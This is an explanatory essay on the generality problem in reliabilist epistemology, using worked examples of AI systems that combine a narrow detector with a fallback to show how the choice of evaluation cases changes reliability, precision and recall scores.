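# The generality problem and the reliability of AI systems that combine a narrow detector with a fallback

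## What is reliability, and what is a detector with a fallback?

Reliability is the share of outputs that are correct over a stated set of cases. The outputs may be a thermometer's readings, an AI system's answers or a person's beliefs. For beliefs, "correct" means true, and epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) call the share a truth ratio. Someone has to choose the set of cases before the share can be calculated, and the choice affects the result. The same system can be right nine times in ten over one set and half the time over another.

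The choice matters most for a common AI design in which a narrow detector triggers a good answer when it recognises the input, and a cruder procedure takes over when it does not.

In everyday talk, people don't specify which cases they mean, usually without harm. The philosopher William Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, pointed out that nobody refutes the claim that a thermometer is reliable by observing that it would give a wrong reading on the sun, because the speaker and listener both have ordinary uses in mind. Problems arise when they have different uses in mind, or when a definition meant for wide use doesn't specify the uses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines reliability as an AI system's "ability to consistently perform its intended function", which leaves open which requests the system must handle consistently. The report's advice that evaluators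 specify a system's intended and unintended uses partly answers this question. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, documented evidence and an "operational envelope", meaning the conditions in which the system has to work.

### Reliable processes and justified beliefs

Philosophers took up truth ratios to explain what separates a justified belief from a lucky hunch. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman (1979) looked at how beliefs are formed. Most people would call a belief unjustified if it came from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, and justified if it came from perception, memory or good reasoning. The first group of processes often leads to error, while the second usually does not. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified when a reliable process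 produced it, a view called process reliabilism.

Goldman wanted a definition of justified belief that did not use words such as "evidence" or "good grounds", because applying those words already involves evaluating the belief. A truth ratio meets this requirement, since anyone can count true and false beliefs without first deciding which were justified. It also allows for degrees of justification. Someone who has had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing that it is one than someone who glimpsed it from far away, and distant glimpses do mislead people more often. Goldman did not specify how high the ratio must be, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) places the threshold below 1.0 and well above 0.5.

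Sound reasoning from false premises often leads to a false conclusion, but it would be odd to blame the reasoning. Goldman therefore called a process conditionally reliable when enough of its outputs are true given that its inputs are true. This refinement applies directly to software. A pocket calculator is conditionally reliable in much this way, since it adds correctly but gives the wrong total if someone enters the wrong figures. The resulting belief is justified only if the beliefs that went in are justified too.

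A justified belief is not always knowledge. It can be false, because the threshold is below 1.0, and nobody can know something false. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that even a justified true belief may not be knowledge. For example, a woman might glance at a dependable clock at nine this morning, not realizing that it stopped at nine last night. She has good reason to trust the clock, but she is right about the time by luck, and most epistemologists would deny that she knows it. Reliabilism about justification is not meant to rule out such luck, so a reliable output can be right by accident, and it can also be wrong.

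The believer also doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. On Goldman's account, a person can hold a justified belief without being able to show that it is justified, and few people who read an answer off a screen could show this. His account fits their situation awkwardly because he confined belief-forming processes, "with some hesitation", to events inside the nervous system, whereas most of what makes an answer on a screen true or false happens inside a machine. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, extended the theory to computer simulations. They argue that researchers may justifiably believe a simulation's results when the simulation is a reliable process, even though it runs through far too many steps for any person to check.

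### Tokens, types and the range of evaluation

Suppose a company runs a text service that people use to find out when shops open. Maria asks about a bakery, reads "7 a.m." and believes it. That event is a process token. It happens once and produces one belief, which is true or false, so it has no truth ratio of its own. We can speak of reliability only if we treat the event as an instance of a process type, a kind that includes many such events. Goldman noted that only types have statistical properties such as "producing truth 80% of the time".

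Maria's token belongs to many types, including reading a text message, believing this service, and believing this service about bakeries. These types have different truth ratios, and the generality problem is that reliabilists need to explain which type counts.

Picking a type does not yet settle the denominator. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, list a further task for the reliabilist, which is to say in which situations the type's performance counts. "Believing this service" might cover last month's questions from one town, every question that anyone will ever send, or every string of letters that a phone can transmit. The tokens that an evaluator decides to count make up the range of evaluation. Write T for the type and E for the range, and the definition of reliability becomes:

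reliability of T over E = (correct tokens of T in E) ÷ (all tokens of T in E)

The type and the range together fix the reference class, the set of cases over which the evaluator takes the share. Different pairs can give the same class. An evaluator who takes the narrow type "believing this service about bakeries" and counts every token gets the same cases, and so the same score, as one who takes the broad type "believing this service" and counts only the bakery questions. But the two choices need different defences. Narrowing the type requires an argument that bakery questions involve a distinct process, while narrowing the range requires an explanation of why other uses of the same process do not matter.

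The range may also include uses that never happen. Goldman left it open whether a "tendency" to produce truths means the actual long-run frequency or the results that the process would give in merely possible uses. Alston thought that only the second reading made sense, since a new thermometer may be reliable before anyone has used it, and an atlas may be reliable even if nobody ever opens it. A clear advantage of this reading is that a type with a single instance no longer automatically scores 0% or 100%. However, someone must now say which possible uses belong in the range, because hardly any way of forming beliefs does well in every conceivable situation. Alston proposed that a reliable process would mostly yield true beliefs across many different situations of the kind people ordinarily meet. He admitted that this draws no sharp line and that what is typical can change with technology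 and culture, but he thought the looseness about right for epistemology.

For a thermometer it may well be, since its typical uses are similar and a good thermometer does about equally well in most of them. The opening-hours service is a harder case because of how it works internally.

### How a detector with a fallback works

The company has checked the hours of 200 shops and stored them in a list. When a question comes in, a detector compares the name in the question with the names on the list. If it finds a match, it fires, and the service sends the stored time for that shop. If it finds none, the service does something else, called the fallback. Each answer therefore reaches the user by one of two paths, called branches.

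The detector can err in two ways. It can fire when it should not. For example, a customer asks about Miller's Bakery in one town, the list has a Miller's Bakery in another, and the service sends a precise but irrelevant time. It can also fail to fire when it should, for example because the customer misspelled the name. The question then goes to the fallback even though the right time is on the list. The fallback therefore receives both questions about shops outside the list and questions about listed shops that the detector missed.

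Designers have four main options for the fallback. The first is to guess, for instance by estimating an opening time from the kind of shop and its street, so that the answer varies with the question. The second is to give a fixed default, such as "9 a.m.", to every question. A default needs no information about the particular shop, and it is right exactly as often as the shops that reach the fallback open at nine. Its score therefore depends entirely on a base rate, the frequency of some feature among the cases considered. The 9 a.m. default can score well in a district of offices and chain stores but badly on a street of bars.

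With the other two options, the service withholds its own answer and either abstains, replying that it does not know, or passes the question to a member of staff or another program. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of models that can decline to make a prediction, covers both. The detector in such a model is an estimate of its confidence in each prediction. The model abstains when a mistake is likely, and a human expert may then take the case.

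Abstentions and handovers make reliability harder to calculate. A reply of "I don't know" gives no opening time, so it is neither right nor wrong, and an evaluator must decide whether to exclude such replies or count them as failures. A handover ends in an answer from staff, so whether that answer counts towards the service's reliability depends on whether the evaluator is testing the software alone or the software and staff together.

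### What the user sees

Maria's message read only "7 a.m.", so she couldn't tell from it whether the time came from the list or from a guess. If the service had used a default of 9 a.m. instead of guessing, a message reading "9 a.m." could have been either a stored time or the default. The branch is hidden in both designs. A service with visible branches would add a label such as "from our checked list" or "estimate", and Maria could then give the two kinds of answer different weight.

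Shun Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, gives a simple model that shows how much this kind of sorting can be worth. Let *a* be the probability that the system's output is true, and let *b* be the probability that the user judges an output rightly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a belief the user ends up with is true is

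ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.9, that comes to 0.54 ÷ 0.58, so about 93% of the user's beliefs are true even though only 60% of the source's outputs are. To achieve this, the user ignores 42 outputs in every 100, including 6 true ones. If the user can do no better than toss a coin, *b* is 0.5 and the formula reduces to *a*, which means the beliefs are only as reliable as the source. Seeing which branch produced an answer can raise *b*, provided that the detector's answers are mostly right and the fallback's mostly wrong. Iizuka regards how well people filter AI outputs in practice as an open empirical question, and warns that users who respond to a program as though it were a person may apply the wrong filter.

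Whether the user can see the branch also affects what kind of source they are dealing with. Believing the service resembles believing a friend who says that the bakery opens at seven, which philosophers call accepting testimony. It also resembles reading the time off a clock. Many philosophers hold that a testifier must have beliefs, intentions or responsibility for what they say, and conclude that machines cannot testify. In *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* (2020), Billy Wheeler argues that at least some robots can. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, recommends treating an AI as if it were a human testifier where appropriate.

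Iizuka shifts the question from the machine to its user, which seems more useful for a detector with a fallback. People seldom take an instrument at face value. When a clock shows six seconds past 1:55, they conclude that it is about five to two, which is true even if the clock is slightly off. Maria can treat a labelled estimate the same way. If she reads "7 a.m. (estimate)", she may conclude that the bakery is probably not on the list and that shops of its kind tend to open early. That belief is more cautious than "it opens at seven", and it can be true even if the bakery opens at 7:30. If the service hides which branch produced the time, it gives her no such clue, and it is natural for her to take the time at face value, as she would a friend's word.

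We need a reference class whether we treat the belief as based on an instrument or on testimony. On the account of instruments that Iizuka takes from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, the instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user needs some basis for assuming that it is, such as past success or other people's word. The reliabilist account of testimony that Wheeler applies to machines also requires the machine to be reliable. Maria has one answer from a service that does very well with 200 shops and less well with the rest. Both accounts therefore have to specify the cases over which the service must do well for her answer to count as reliable.

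## How does the choice of cases change the score of such a system?

In an invented example, a mapping company has 10,000 roadside photographs, and 1,430 of them show a barn. Its software must answer "barn" or "no barn" for each photograph. A detector built for one common style of barn answers "barn" for 1,000 photographs. It is right about 980 of them, and the other 20 show large sheds. The remaining 9,000 photographs go to the fallback, and 450 of these show barns that the detector missed.

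Let p be the share of cases on which the detector fires, a₁ the accuracy of the detector's answers and a₀ the accuracy of the fallback's answers. Then

overall accuracy = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀

This is a weighted average of the two branches. Here p is 0.1 and a₁ is 0.98, so the detector adds 9.8 percentage points to the score however the company handles the other 90% of the photographs.

In design A, the fallback always answers "no barn". This answer is right for 8,550 of its 9,000 photographs, or 95%, so the overall score is 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.95, or 95.3%. However, the system finds only 980 of the 1,430 barns.

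The fallback in design B guesses as if by tossing a fair coin. On average it answers "barn" 4,500 times and is right 225 times, and it answers "no barn" 4,500 times and is right 4,275 times. Half its answers are correct, which brings the overall score down to 54.8%. Including the detector's 1,000 "barn" answers, design B answers "barn" 5,500 times and is right only 1,205 times.

| Cases counted | Design A: default "no barn" | Design B: even guess |
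|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 9,530 of 10,000 (95.3%) | 5,480 of 10,000 (54.8%) |
| Detector fired | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 980 of 1,000 (98%) |
| Fallback answered | 8,550 of 9,000 (95%) | 4,500 of 9,000 (50%) |
| Same answer given: "barn" | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 1,205 of 5,500 (21.9%) |
| Same answer given: "no barn" | 8,550 of 9,000 (95%) | 4,275 of 4,500 (95%) |
| Real barns | 980 of 1,430 (68.5%) | 1,205 of 1,430 (84.3%) |

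Suppose design B's detector fires on a photograph of a barn, and B correctly outputs "barn". That output belongs to four groups: all of B's outputs, which are right 54.8% of the time, the detector's outputs (98%), B's "barn" answers (21.9%), and B's answers about real barns (84.3%). Only the choice of group changes the score, since the photograph and the software stay the same.

The choice of cases can also reverse the ranking of the designs. A scores 40 points higher than B over all inputs, but B scores higher on barns alone because it answers "barn" so often.

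### Precision and recall

Two rows of the table are known as precision, the share of a system's "barn" answers that are right, and recall, the share of real barns to which it answers "barn". Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, show that overall accuracy is also an average of recall and the share of negative cases classified correctly, weighted by the base rates. Design A classifies 68.5% of the barns and 99.8% of the barnless photographs correctly, and since barnless photographs make up 85.7% of the total, the weighted average is again 95.3%.

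Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that precision is the wrong way to judge a forecaster. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his own list, the mistake is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the detective's list. A forecaster is in the detective's position, so forecasts should be judged against the events that occurred, whereas precision takes the forecasts as the standard.

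This is a persuasive account of a forecaster's skill, but a person who has just read the answer "barn" can't apply the recall figure, because it covers only photographs of real barns and they don't yet know whether this is one. They can use precision, the share of "barn" answers that are correct, because they know which answer they received.

### A default that is right without discriminating

Design A's fallback would answer "no barn" whatever the picture showed. It is right 95% of the time only because 95% of the photographs that reach it have no barn. The detector raises that share from 85.7% by removing 980 photographs of barns. Design B's fallback tosses a coin, so its guesses have no connection with what is in the picture, but its "no barn" guesses are also right 95% of the time for the same reason.

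Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that Finley was right in 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts, and that within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, shows that Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and correctly predicted 28 of the 51 that occurred, while a constant forecast of "no tornado" would have predicted none. Ebert and Milne note that his 28 successes were about 15 times what chance would have given him.

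A detector raises overall accuracy only if more than half of its firings are correct, because each correct firing replaces a wrong default answer with a right one, and each false alarm replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Compared with the constant forecast, Finley gained 28 correct answers and lost 72, a net loss of 44. The barn detector gains 980 and loses 20. A company that cares only about overall accuracy may therefore do best to switch off a useful detector. Ebert and Milne found such a case in Swiss avalanche data. The forecasting method's precision never rose above 30% at any threshold, so the most accurate policy would have been never to forecast an avalanche.

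A default response can also score well on AI benchmarks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service tasks. Its airline section includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned an empty response to everything passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that doing nothing passes only 5 of 115 tasks, or about 4%, in the retail section. An agent that does nothing is equally incapable in both sections, but it scores higher on the airline tasks because inaction satisfies more of them.

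The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a remedy within months of Finley's article. His score is recall minus the false alarm rate, which is the share of negative cases that the system wrongly labels positive. Always answering "no" scores 0 − 0, always answering "yes" scores 1 − 1, and flipping a fair coin scores 0.5 − 0.5, so all three score 0.

Peirce, as Murphy describes his reasoning, treated a forecaster as a mixture of an infallible method, which makes a share *i* of the predictions, and a random method, which makes the rest and predicts "tornado" at some rate *r*. This mixture resembles a detector with a guessing fallback. Recall is *i* + (1 − *i*)*r* and the false alarm rate is (1 − *i*)*r*, so recall minus the false alarm rate is *i*. Finley's score was 0.523, as if he had known the answer on 52% of occasions and guessed on the others. In the barn example, design A scores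 0.68 and design B scores 0.34.

Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's score is the only one in the forecasting literature suited to rare and severe events, partly because it penalises a miss more heavily than a false alarm when the event is rare. With 1,430 barns and 8,570 other photographs, a miss lowers the score about six times as much as a false alarm. That ratio comes from the counts, and nobody has estimated the harm that either error does. Ebert and Milne accept that weighting errors this way would be a defect for events that are severe but common.

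### How one branch can hide the other

The overall score alone is not enough to work out how good the barn detector is. In design B, the detector is right 98% of the time, but the system scores 54.8%. A system with a useless detector can score higher. If the company replaced the detector with one that fires on 1,000 photographs at random, and kept "no barn" as the default, the new detector would be right only 14.3% of the time, the base rate of barns. The default would be right on about 85.7% of the other photographs, and the whole system would score 78.6%. That is 24 points more than design B, entirely because of the fallback.

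The overall score also depends on p. If the company used design B in a district where the detector fired on half the photographs, and each branch stayed as accurate as before, the score would rise from 54.8% to 74%. This rise would look like progress, although the software had not changed.

The same averaging affects groups of people. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes accuracy over a full sample as a weighted average that the largest groups dominate. It recommends reporting the worst-served group's result beside the average, and defining the groups before testing, according to the decision at stake. For design B, the equivalent would be to publish the fallback's 50% next to the overall 54.8%.

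The scores also depend on how evaluators draw the groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared groups based on patients' recorded characteristics with groups that the researchers discovered in the data. The system's accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across the recorded groups and from 61% to 92% across the discovered ones. Differences in base rates may explain part of the wider range, since the share of positive cases in the discovered groups ranged from 8% to 61%.

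### The same detector at a different base rate

Suppose the company moves to a region with only 143 barns in 100,000 photographs. Barns might be scarce because the region is mostly forest, or because a film company has replaced most of them with painted fronts. If the detector still finds 68.5% of barns and flags about 0.23% of barnless photographs, it will find 98 barns and raise about 233 false alarms. Its precision falls from 98% to about 30%, while its recall stays the same.

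If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

As barns become rarer, πR approaches zero and (1 − π)F approaches F, so false alarms eventually outnumber finds unless F is tiny. Baygin and colleagues calculated this effect for a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Its precision falls from 88.9% when half the cases are positive to 0.8% when one in a thousand is. Its accuracy meanwhile rises from 85% to 90%, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would think the classifier had improved.

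Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this with a real detector of economic announcements. It fires when the price of a stock market future moves sharply within two minutes, and official records show whether an announcement took place at that moment. The researchers ran it unaltered over three pools of candidate times:

- On the US Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, every candidate was a real announcement, and all 126 firings were correct.
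- On the first Friday of each month, when jobs figures usually come out, 82% of candidates were real and 111 of 122 firings were correct (91%).
- On business days 6 to 16 of each month, the window for inflation figures, about 10% of candidates were real and 109 of 596 firings were correct (18%).

The precision across all three pools was 41%, which is not representative of any one pool. Averaging the results for the Federal Reserve and jobs pools would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the inflation pool, while the formula above predicted 17.7%.

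The Federal Reserve pool is an especially poor test because it contains no negative cases, so the detector could not have raised a false alarm there. The formula also calls for some caution, because the detector's recall changed along with the base rate. It caught 90% of the Federal Reserve's announcements but only about two-thirds of those in each of the other pools. To predict precision in a new setting, an evaluator needs values of R and F that hold in that setting.

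The base rate depends on what we choose to count as one case, so it can change even when the world stays the same. Ebert and Milne call this the scope problem. A large enough region is almost sure to have an avalanche somewhere, so a forecast for it is uninformative, while a forecast for a single slope concerns a very rare event. Suppose the mapping company cuts each of its original photographs into 100 tiles and each barn fits inside one tile. Now only 1,430 tiles in a million contain a barn, and a program that answers "no barn" to every tile is right 99.86% of the time, compared with 85.7% on whole photographs.

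### What changes when the user sees the branch

An evaluator with labelled photographs can calculate every row of the table, but a user who receives a single answer can apply only the rows for all inputs and for that answer, unless the user can tell which branch of the system produced it.

In design A, the user doesn't need to see which branch produced an answer, because only the detector answers "barn" and only the default answers "no barn". In design B, both branches can answer "barn", and a user who can't see the branch knows only that a "barn" answer is right 21.9% of the time. If the company labels each answer with its branch, the user can know that a "barn" is right 98% of the time when it comes from the detector and 5% of the time when it comes from the coin toss. The label doesn't change any answer or the overall score of 54.8%, but the user now knows which 1,000 of the 5,500 "barn"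 answers to rely on.

Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, built labels of this kind for neural networks. They object to using a model's overall accuracy as grounds for trusting each of its predictions. Their method finds the training examples that the network represents as most similar to the new input. If all of these examples belong to the class the network predicted, the output is labelled "I know". If only some do, the label is "I may know". If none do, or if there are no similar examples, the label is "I don't know". These labels are more useful to the user than a single average, but somebody still has to count how often predictions labelled "I know" are right. The user is then relying on the accuracy of that narrower class of predictions instead of the accuracy of all predictions.

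The company could also remove the fallback's answers. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine ways of building classifiers that reject doubtful outputs and leave the wider system to deal with them. The main benefit was that many wrong answers became rejections. The paper also warns that a system can avoid every error by rejecting everything, which makes it useless. If design B abstained instead of tossing a coin, it would avoid 4,500 errors but lose 4,500 lucky hits. Its answers would be right 98% of the time, but it would answer only 9.8% of the photographs correctly.

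## What is the generality problem?

An evaluator can publish every row of the barn table and let readers pick the one they need, but a process reliabilist has to specify which type of process counts before the theory can determine whether a belief is justified.

Goldman noticed the generality problem in the same 1979 essay that set out process reliabilism. Richard Feldman named it and pressed it as an objection in *Reliability and Justification* (1985). The best-known statement is the 1998 paper by Conee and Feldman, who call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

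### One belief, many types

Their main example is deliberately ordinary. Smith has good eyesight and knows the common trees. She looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple close by, and believes that there is a maple near the house. Almost anyone would call her belief justified. But the event that produced it belongs to all of these types:

- forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable
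- judging that a maple is near from the distinctive look of maple leaves, which is much more reliable
- classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves
- identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable

The last description fits Smith because a window pane is a solid obstruction, even though it is transparent. Every further property of the event gives another type, so the list of types has no end.

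With so many types available, it is easy to decide intuitively whether a belief is justified and then pick a type that makes reliabilism agree. Feldman suspected in 1985 that some of the theory's appeal came from people doing this. He added that critics can also pick a type that makes the theory conflict with intuition.

Conee and Feldman therefore set three requirements for a solution. The first is that it must be principled, giving a general rule instead of a fresh choice for each case. They compare an unprincipled solution to a theory that horses win races by being "the suitable type" of horse, where the theorist identifies the suitable type only after seeing which horse won. The rule may be vague or depend on context, but it must yield a process type wherever there is a definite fact about justification.

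The rule must also give defensible verdicts. A rule that sorted beliefs by the day of the week would be perfectly general but useless. Finally, the rule must stay true to the spirit of reliabilism. A rule with only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would give plausible verdicts, but they would depend on judgements about evidence, which Goldman wanted his definition to avoid.

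### Too narrow and too broad

Proposed rules tend to fail in one of two ways, which Feldman called the single case problem and the no-distinction problem.

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, illustrates the single case problem with someone who believes that they are looking at a computer. The process that produces this belief can be described as visual perception, as visual perception under favourable conditions, or as visual perception under favourable conditions at that place and time. If the narrowest type contains only this belief, its reliability is 100% when the belief is true and 0% when it is false. Reliability would then be equivalent to truth, so a belief would be justified if and only if it was true.

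Alston counted possible uses as well as actual ones, which gives the narrow type more members but does not solve the problem. Conee and Feldman consider a type made up of all events that share every causally active feature, from the initial experience to the resulting belief. Such events can recur, but they always end in the same belief. If that belief is a truth of arithmetic, such as that 17 times 23 is 391, the type is perfectly reliable even if the person guessed.

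They also imagine two people looking at an elm leaf with an exact number of notches found only on elm leaves. Smith recognises the leaf. Jones counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is his magic number for elms. Since only elms produce that exact visual experience, the narrow types for Jones's numerology and Smith's knowledge of trees are both completely reliable. To tell the two apart, a reliabilist needs a broader type that includes what Jones does with other leaves.

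Broad types have the opposite defect. Goldman listed brief and hasty scanning among the ways of forming beliefs. A glance into the garden is enough to justify the belief that it has a tree, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves the tree has. If brief scanning is the relevant type, both beliefs get the same rating. Sorting beliefs by specificity does not help much. "This is a giraffe" and "this is a crocodile" both name a species, but ordinary observers easily confuse crocodiles with alligators, while a nearby giraffe is hard to mistake for another animal.

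Alston hoped psychology would determine how broad the type should be. On his view, only one type is psychologically real for each belief, the one corresponding to the function the mind actually carries out. Conee and Feldman reply with the example of a pot of water boiling at sea level. The event is a case of bringing water to the boil at sea-level pressure, of bringing water to the boil, and of bringing a liquid to the boil, and all three descriptions are physically real. Smith's mind likewise carries out both a narrow function from this leaf shape to "maple" and a broader one from leaf shapes to species. James Beebe and Jack Lyons, among others, have since proposed more detailed rules.

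The barn software shows both failures. Under the type "answer from design B", the detector's finds and the coin tosses are both 54.8% reliable. Under the type "answer to this very photograph", every correct answer is 100% reliable.

### The reference class problem for probability

The generality problem is closely related to the reference class problem in statistics. Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a 60-year-old man will die this year. He smokes, cycles and lives in Glasgow, and the death rate differs among 60-year-olds, smokers, cyclists and Glaswegians. His probability of dying therefore seems to depend on which of these classes the insurer puts him in.

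Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies, and many consider it fatal to that view. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the other main interpretations of probability also face it, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief or as physical tendencies.

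As in Smith's case, one event falls into many classes with different frequencies. But the insurer wants to know how likely a statement is to be true, whereas the reliabilist wants to know whether someone arrived at a belief in a good way. Someone who guesses that 17 times 23 is 391 has a belief that could not have been false, but guessing is not a good way to arrive at it.

The insurer can also use several answers, one for each class, and choose among them when setting a premium. But a reliabilist who says only that Smith's belief is well formed as a case of sight and badly formed as a case of seeing past an obstruction has not said whether it is justified. Having many cases also helps the insurer more than the reliabilist. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot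 solve it for a single individual.

### Is it everybody's problem?

The generality problem would count less against reliabilism if rival theories also had to solve it. Conee and Feldman favour evidentialism, a rival theory on which a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence. A person can have good evidence for something and still believe it for a bad reason, so evidentialists also need to say which evidence a belief is based on. Juan Comesaña argued in 2006 that this is intuitively the same problem, and that reliabilists can use any solution to it.

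Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, gives a different argument. A doctor called Sandra has to judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a simple model that she knows is more reliable at this than doctors are. She first checks whether the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was above 91. If it was, she checks whether the patient is older than 62.5, and if so, whether the patient has sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. Following the model, she concludes that the patient is at low risk. Any sensible theory should count her belief as justified, and the obvious justification is that she knows the model is reliable and knows that she used it. But her belief also belongs to countless other types, so anyone who accepts this justification has to explain why the model's record is the one that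 matters.

Bishop's second character, Paula, shows why the account can't be casual. She balances her chequebook from noon until 4:55, doing a few thousand simple sums, and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these beliefs by saying they came from a highly reliable process, namely whatever produced her beliefs between noon and five. Sandra can't set herself apart by saying that she chose her method in advance, because Paula could have done the same. Both can also reason that most beliefs from their source are true, so a given belief from it probably is.

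A critic of reliabilism might answer that the medical facts alone justify Sandra's belief, and that the model only helped her see what they supported. Bishop replies that someone with only the vaguest ideas about Lincoln can justifiably believe that he was the sixteenth president on the word of a reliable expert in American history. In that case, the justification has to come from the expert's reliability. If a rival theorist did find a principle that distinguished Sandra's case from Paula's, reliabilists could use it too.

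Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, answers that an evidentialist can explain Bishop's examples without facing any such problem. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) makes a similar case against Comesaña. Evidentialists can naturally reply that Paula's evidence includes the fact that she spent the last five minutes daydreaming instead of adding, and that her evidence as a whole does not support the daydreams. This seems right, but it amounts to telling her to use the success rate of daydreams instead of that of the afternoon. The evidentialist therefore avoids a question about types of process but still faces Hájek's question about classes of event.

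If Bishop is right, the generality problem is no longer a reason to prefer evidentialism, but reliabilists still have no type for Smith's belief. They also need a type for every belief, while their rivals need one only where a belief rests on knowledge of a method's reliability. Bishop concludes that either the problem has a solution or there is no plausible theory of justification. People who trust software because of its track record are in Sandra's position, so they have to say which track record they mean, whatever theory of justification they hold.

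### Do people already agree on the type?

Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, suspects that philosophers have made the choice of description look harder than it is. Most people shown a new Mercedes will agree that it is reliable without asking under which description. He draws on research by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, who found that people sort objects at a "basic level". People usually call a chair a "chair" rather than "furniture" or a "kitchen chair", because "chair" is broad enough to be economical and narrow enough to be informative. Olsson expects most people to treat beliefs the same way, describing a woman looking at a tree as "seeing a tree" and calling that reliable.

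Olsson proposes an experiment in which two groups watch about twenty short films of people forming beliefs. One group says whether each belief is justified, and the other says whether the person acquired it in a reliable way. If the answers match, the reliabilist's definition fits ordinary usage, even if nobody can state the rule behind it. Olsson knew of no such experiment when he wrote, so he was predicting a match. He replies to the case of brief scanning that the question at issue affects both judgements. Viewers may well call a quick look reliable when the belief is that there is a tree, and unreliable when it is that the tree has 55,678 leaves.

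This answer is reasonable for seeing and hearing, which everyone has practised since infancy, but it is less helpful for a machine whose workings are hidden. If people watched a film of Maria reading "7 a.m." on her phone, they would probably agree that she looked it up, but that description applies whether the system checked the time or guessed it. They could all agree on one type and still miss the difference between the system's branches.

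Mark Heller replied in 1995 that no fixed rule is needed because the speaker's context determines the type. *Reliabilism and Relativism* (2015) compares this to "the cat is on the mat", where the conversation determines which cat the speaker means. "The process that produced her belief" would work in the same way.

Conee and Feldman accept that context sometimes settles which types of process are relevant. If a man has just listed three ways of starting his old car, and then calls the way he started it today reliable, his listeners know which types he means. But someone who remarks that Smith knows there is a maple outside has usually mentioned no process and may not have thought of one. Speakers can also have in mind a type that the actual process doesn't belong to. For example, Jones might see Smith get a brief glimpse of a bird in bad light and judge that her belief about its species is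 unjustified, when in fact she recognised its song.

*Reliabilism and Relativism* repairs Heller's view by making the relevant type depend on what the speakers' purposes require rather than on what they have in mind. When an impatient driver crashes at a congested roundabout, the best explanation for a jury is the driver's recklessness, and the best explanation for a transport planner is the traffic. Each could be wrong about which explanation serves their purpose, so the choice is not simply up to them. Similarly, the relevant type is the one that best explains the belief given the evaluator's purpose. The drawback is that a belief may be justified relative to one purpose and unjustified relative to another. According to the paper, the best explanation also cannot always be computed from the context, and Conee and Feldman could fairly ask whether that leaves a principle at all. This matters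 less for an engineer, since a company that buys barn-finding software can usually say what it wants the software for.

### Which type, and which tokens of it

A purpose may determine the type of process without determining the range of cases over which to evaluate it. These two choices are hard to separate for Smith, because looking through clean glass could be part of her process or part of her surroundings, and nothing in her experience shows which. With software, an engineer can check a log to see which branch gave each answer, and then vary the type and the range separately.

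In the barn example, the score rises when an evaluator counts only the detector's answers instead of all of design B's answers, which changes the type. Testing the same detector in the region where barns are scarce changes only the range, and lowers the score. A rule that sorts processes by their internal workings could justify the rise, but it does not address the fall unless it treats the region as part of the process.

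## What do the barn facade cases show about choosing the cases?

When the mapping company moved its barn detector to a region with few barns, the detector's precision fell even though it worked the same way. Epistemologists have long discussed a thought experiment that has the same structure, but with a person in place of the detector.

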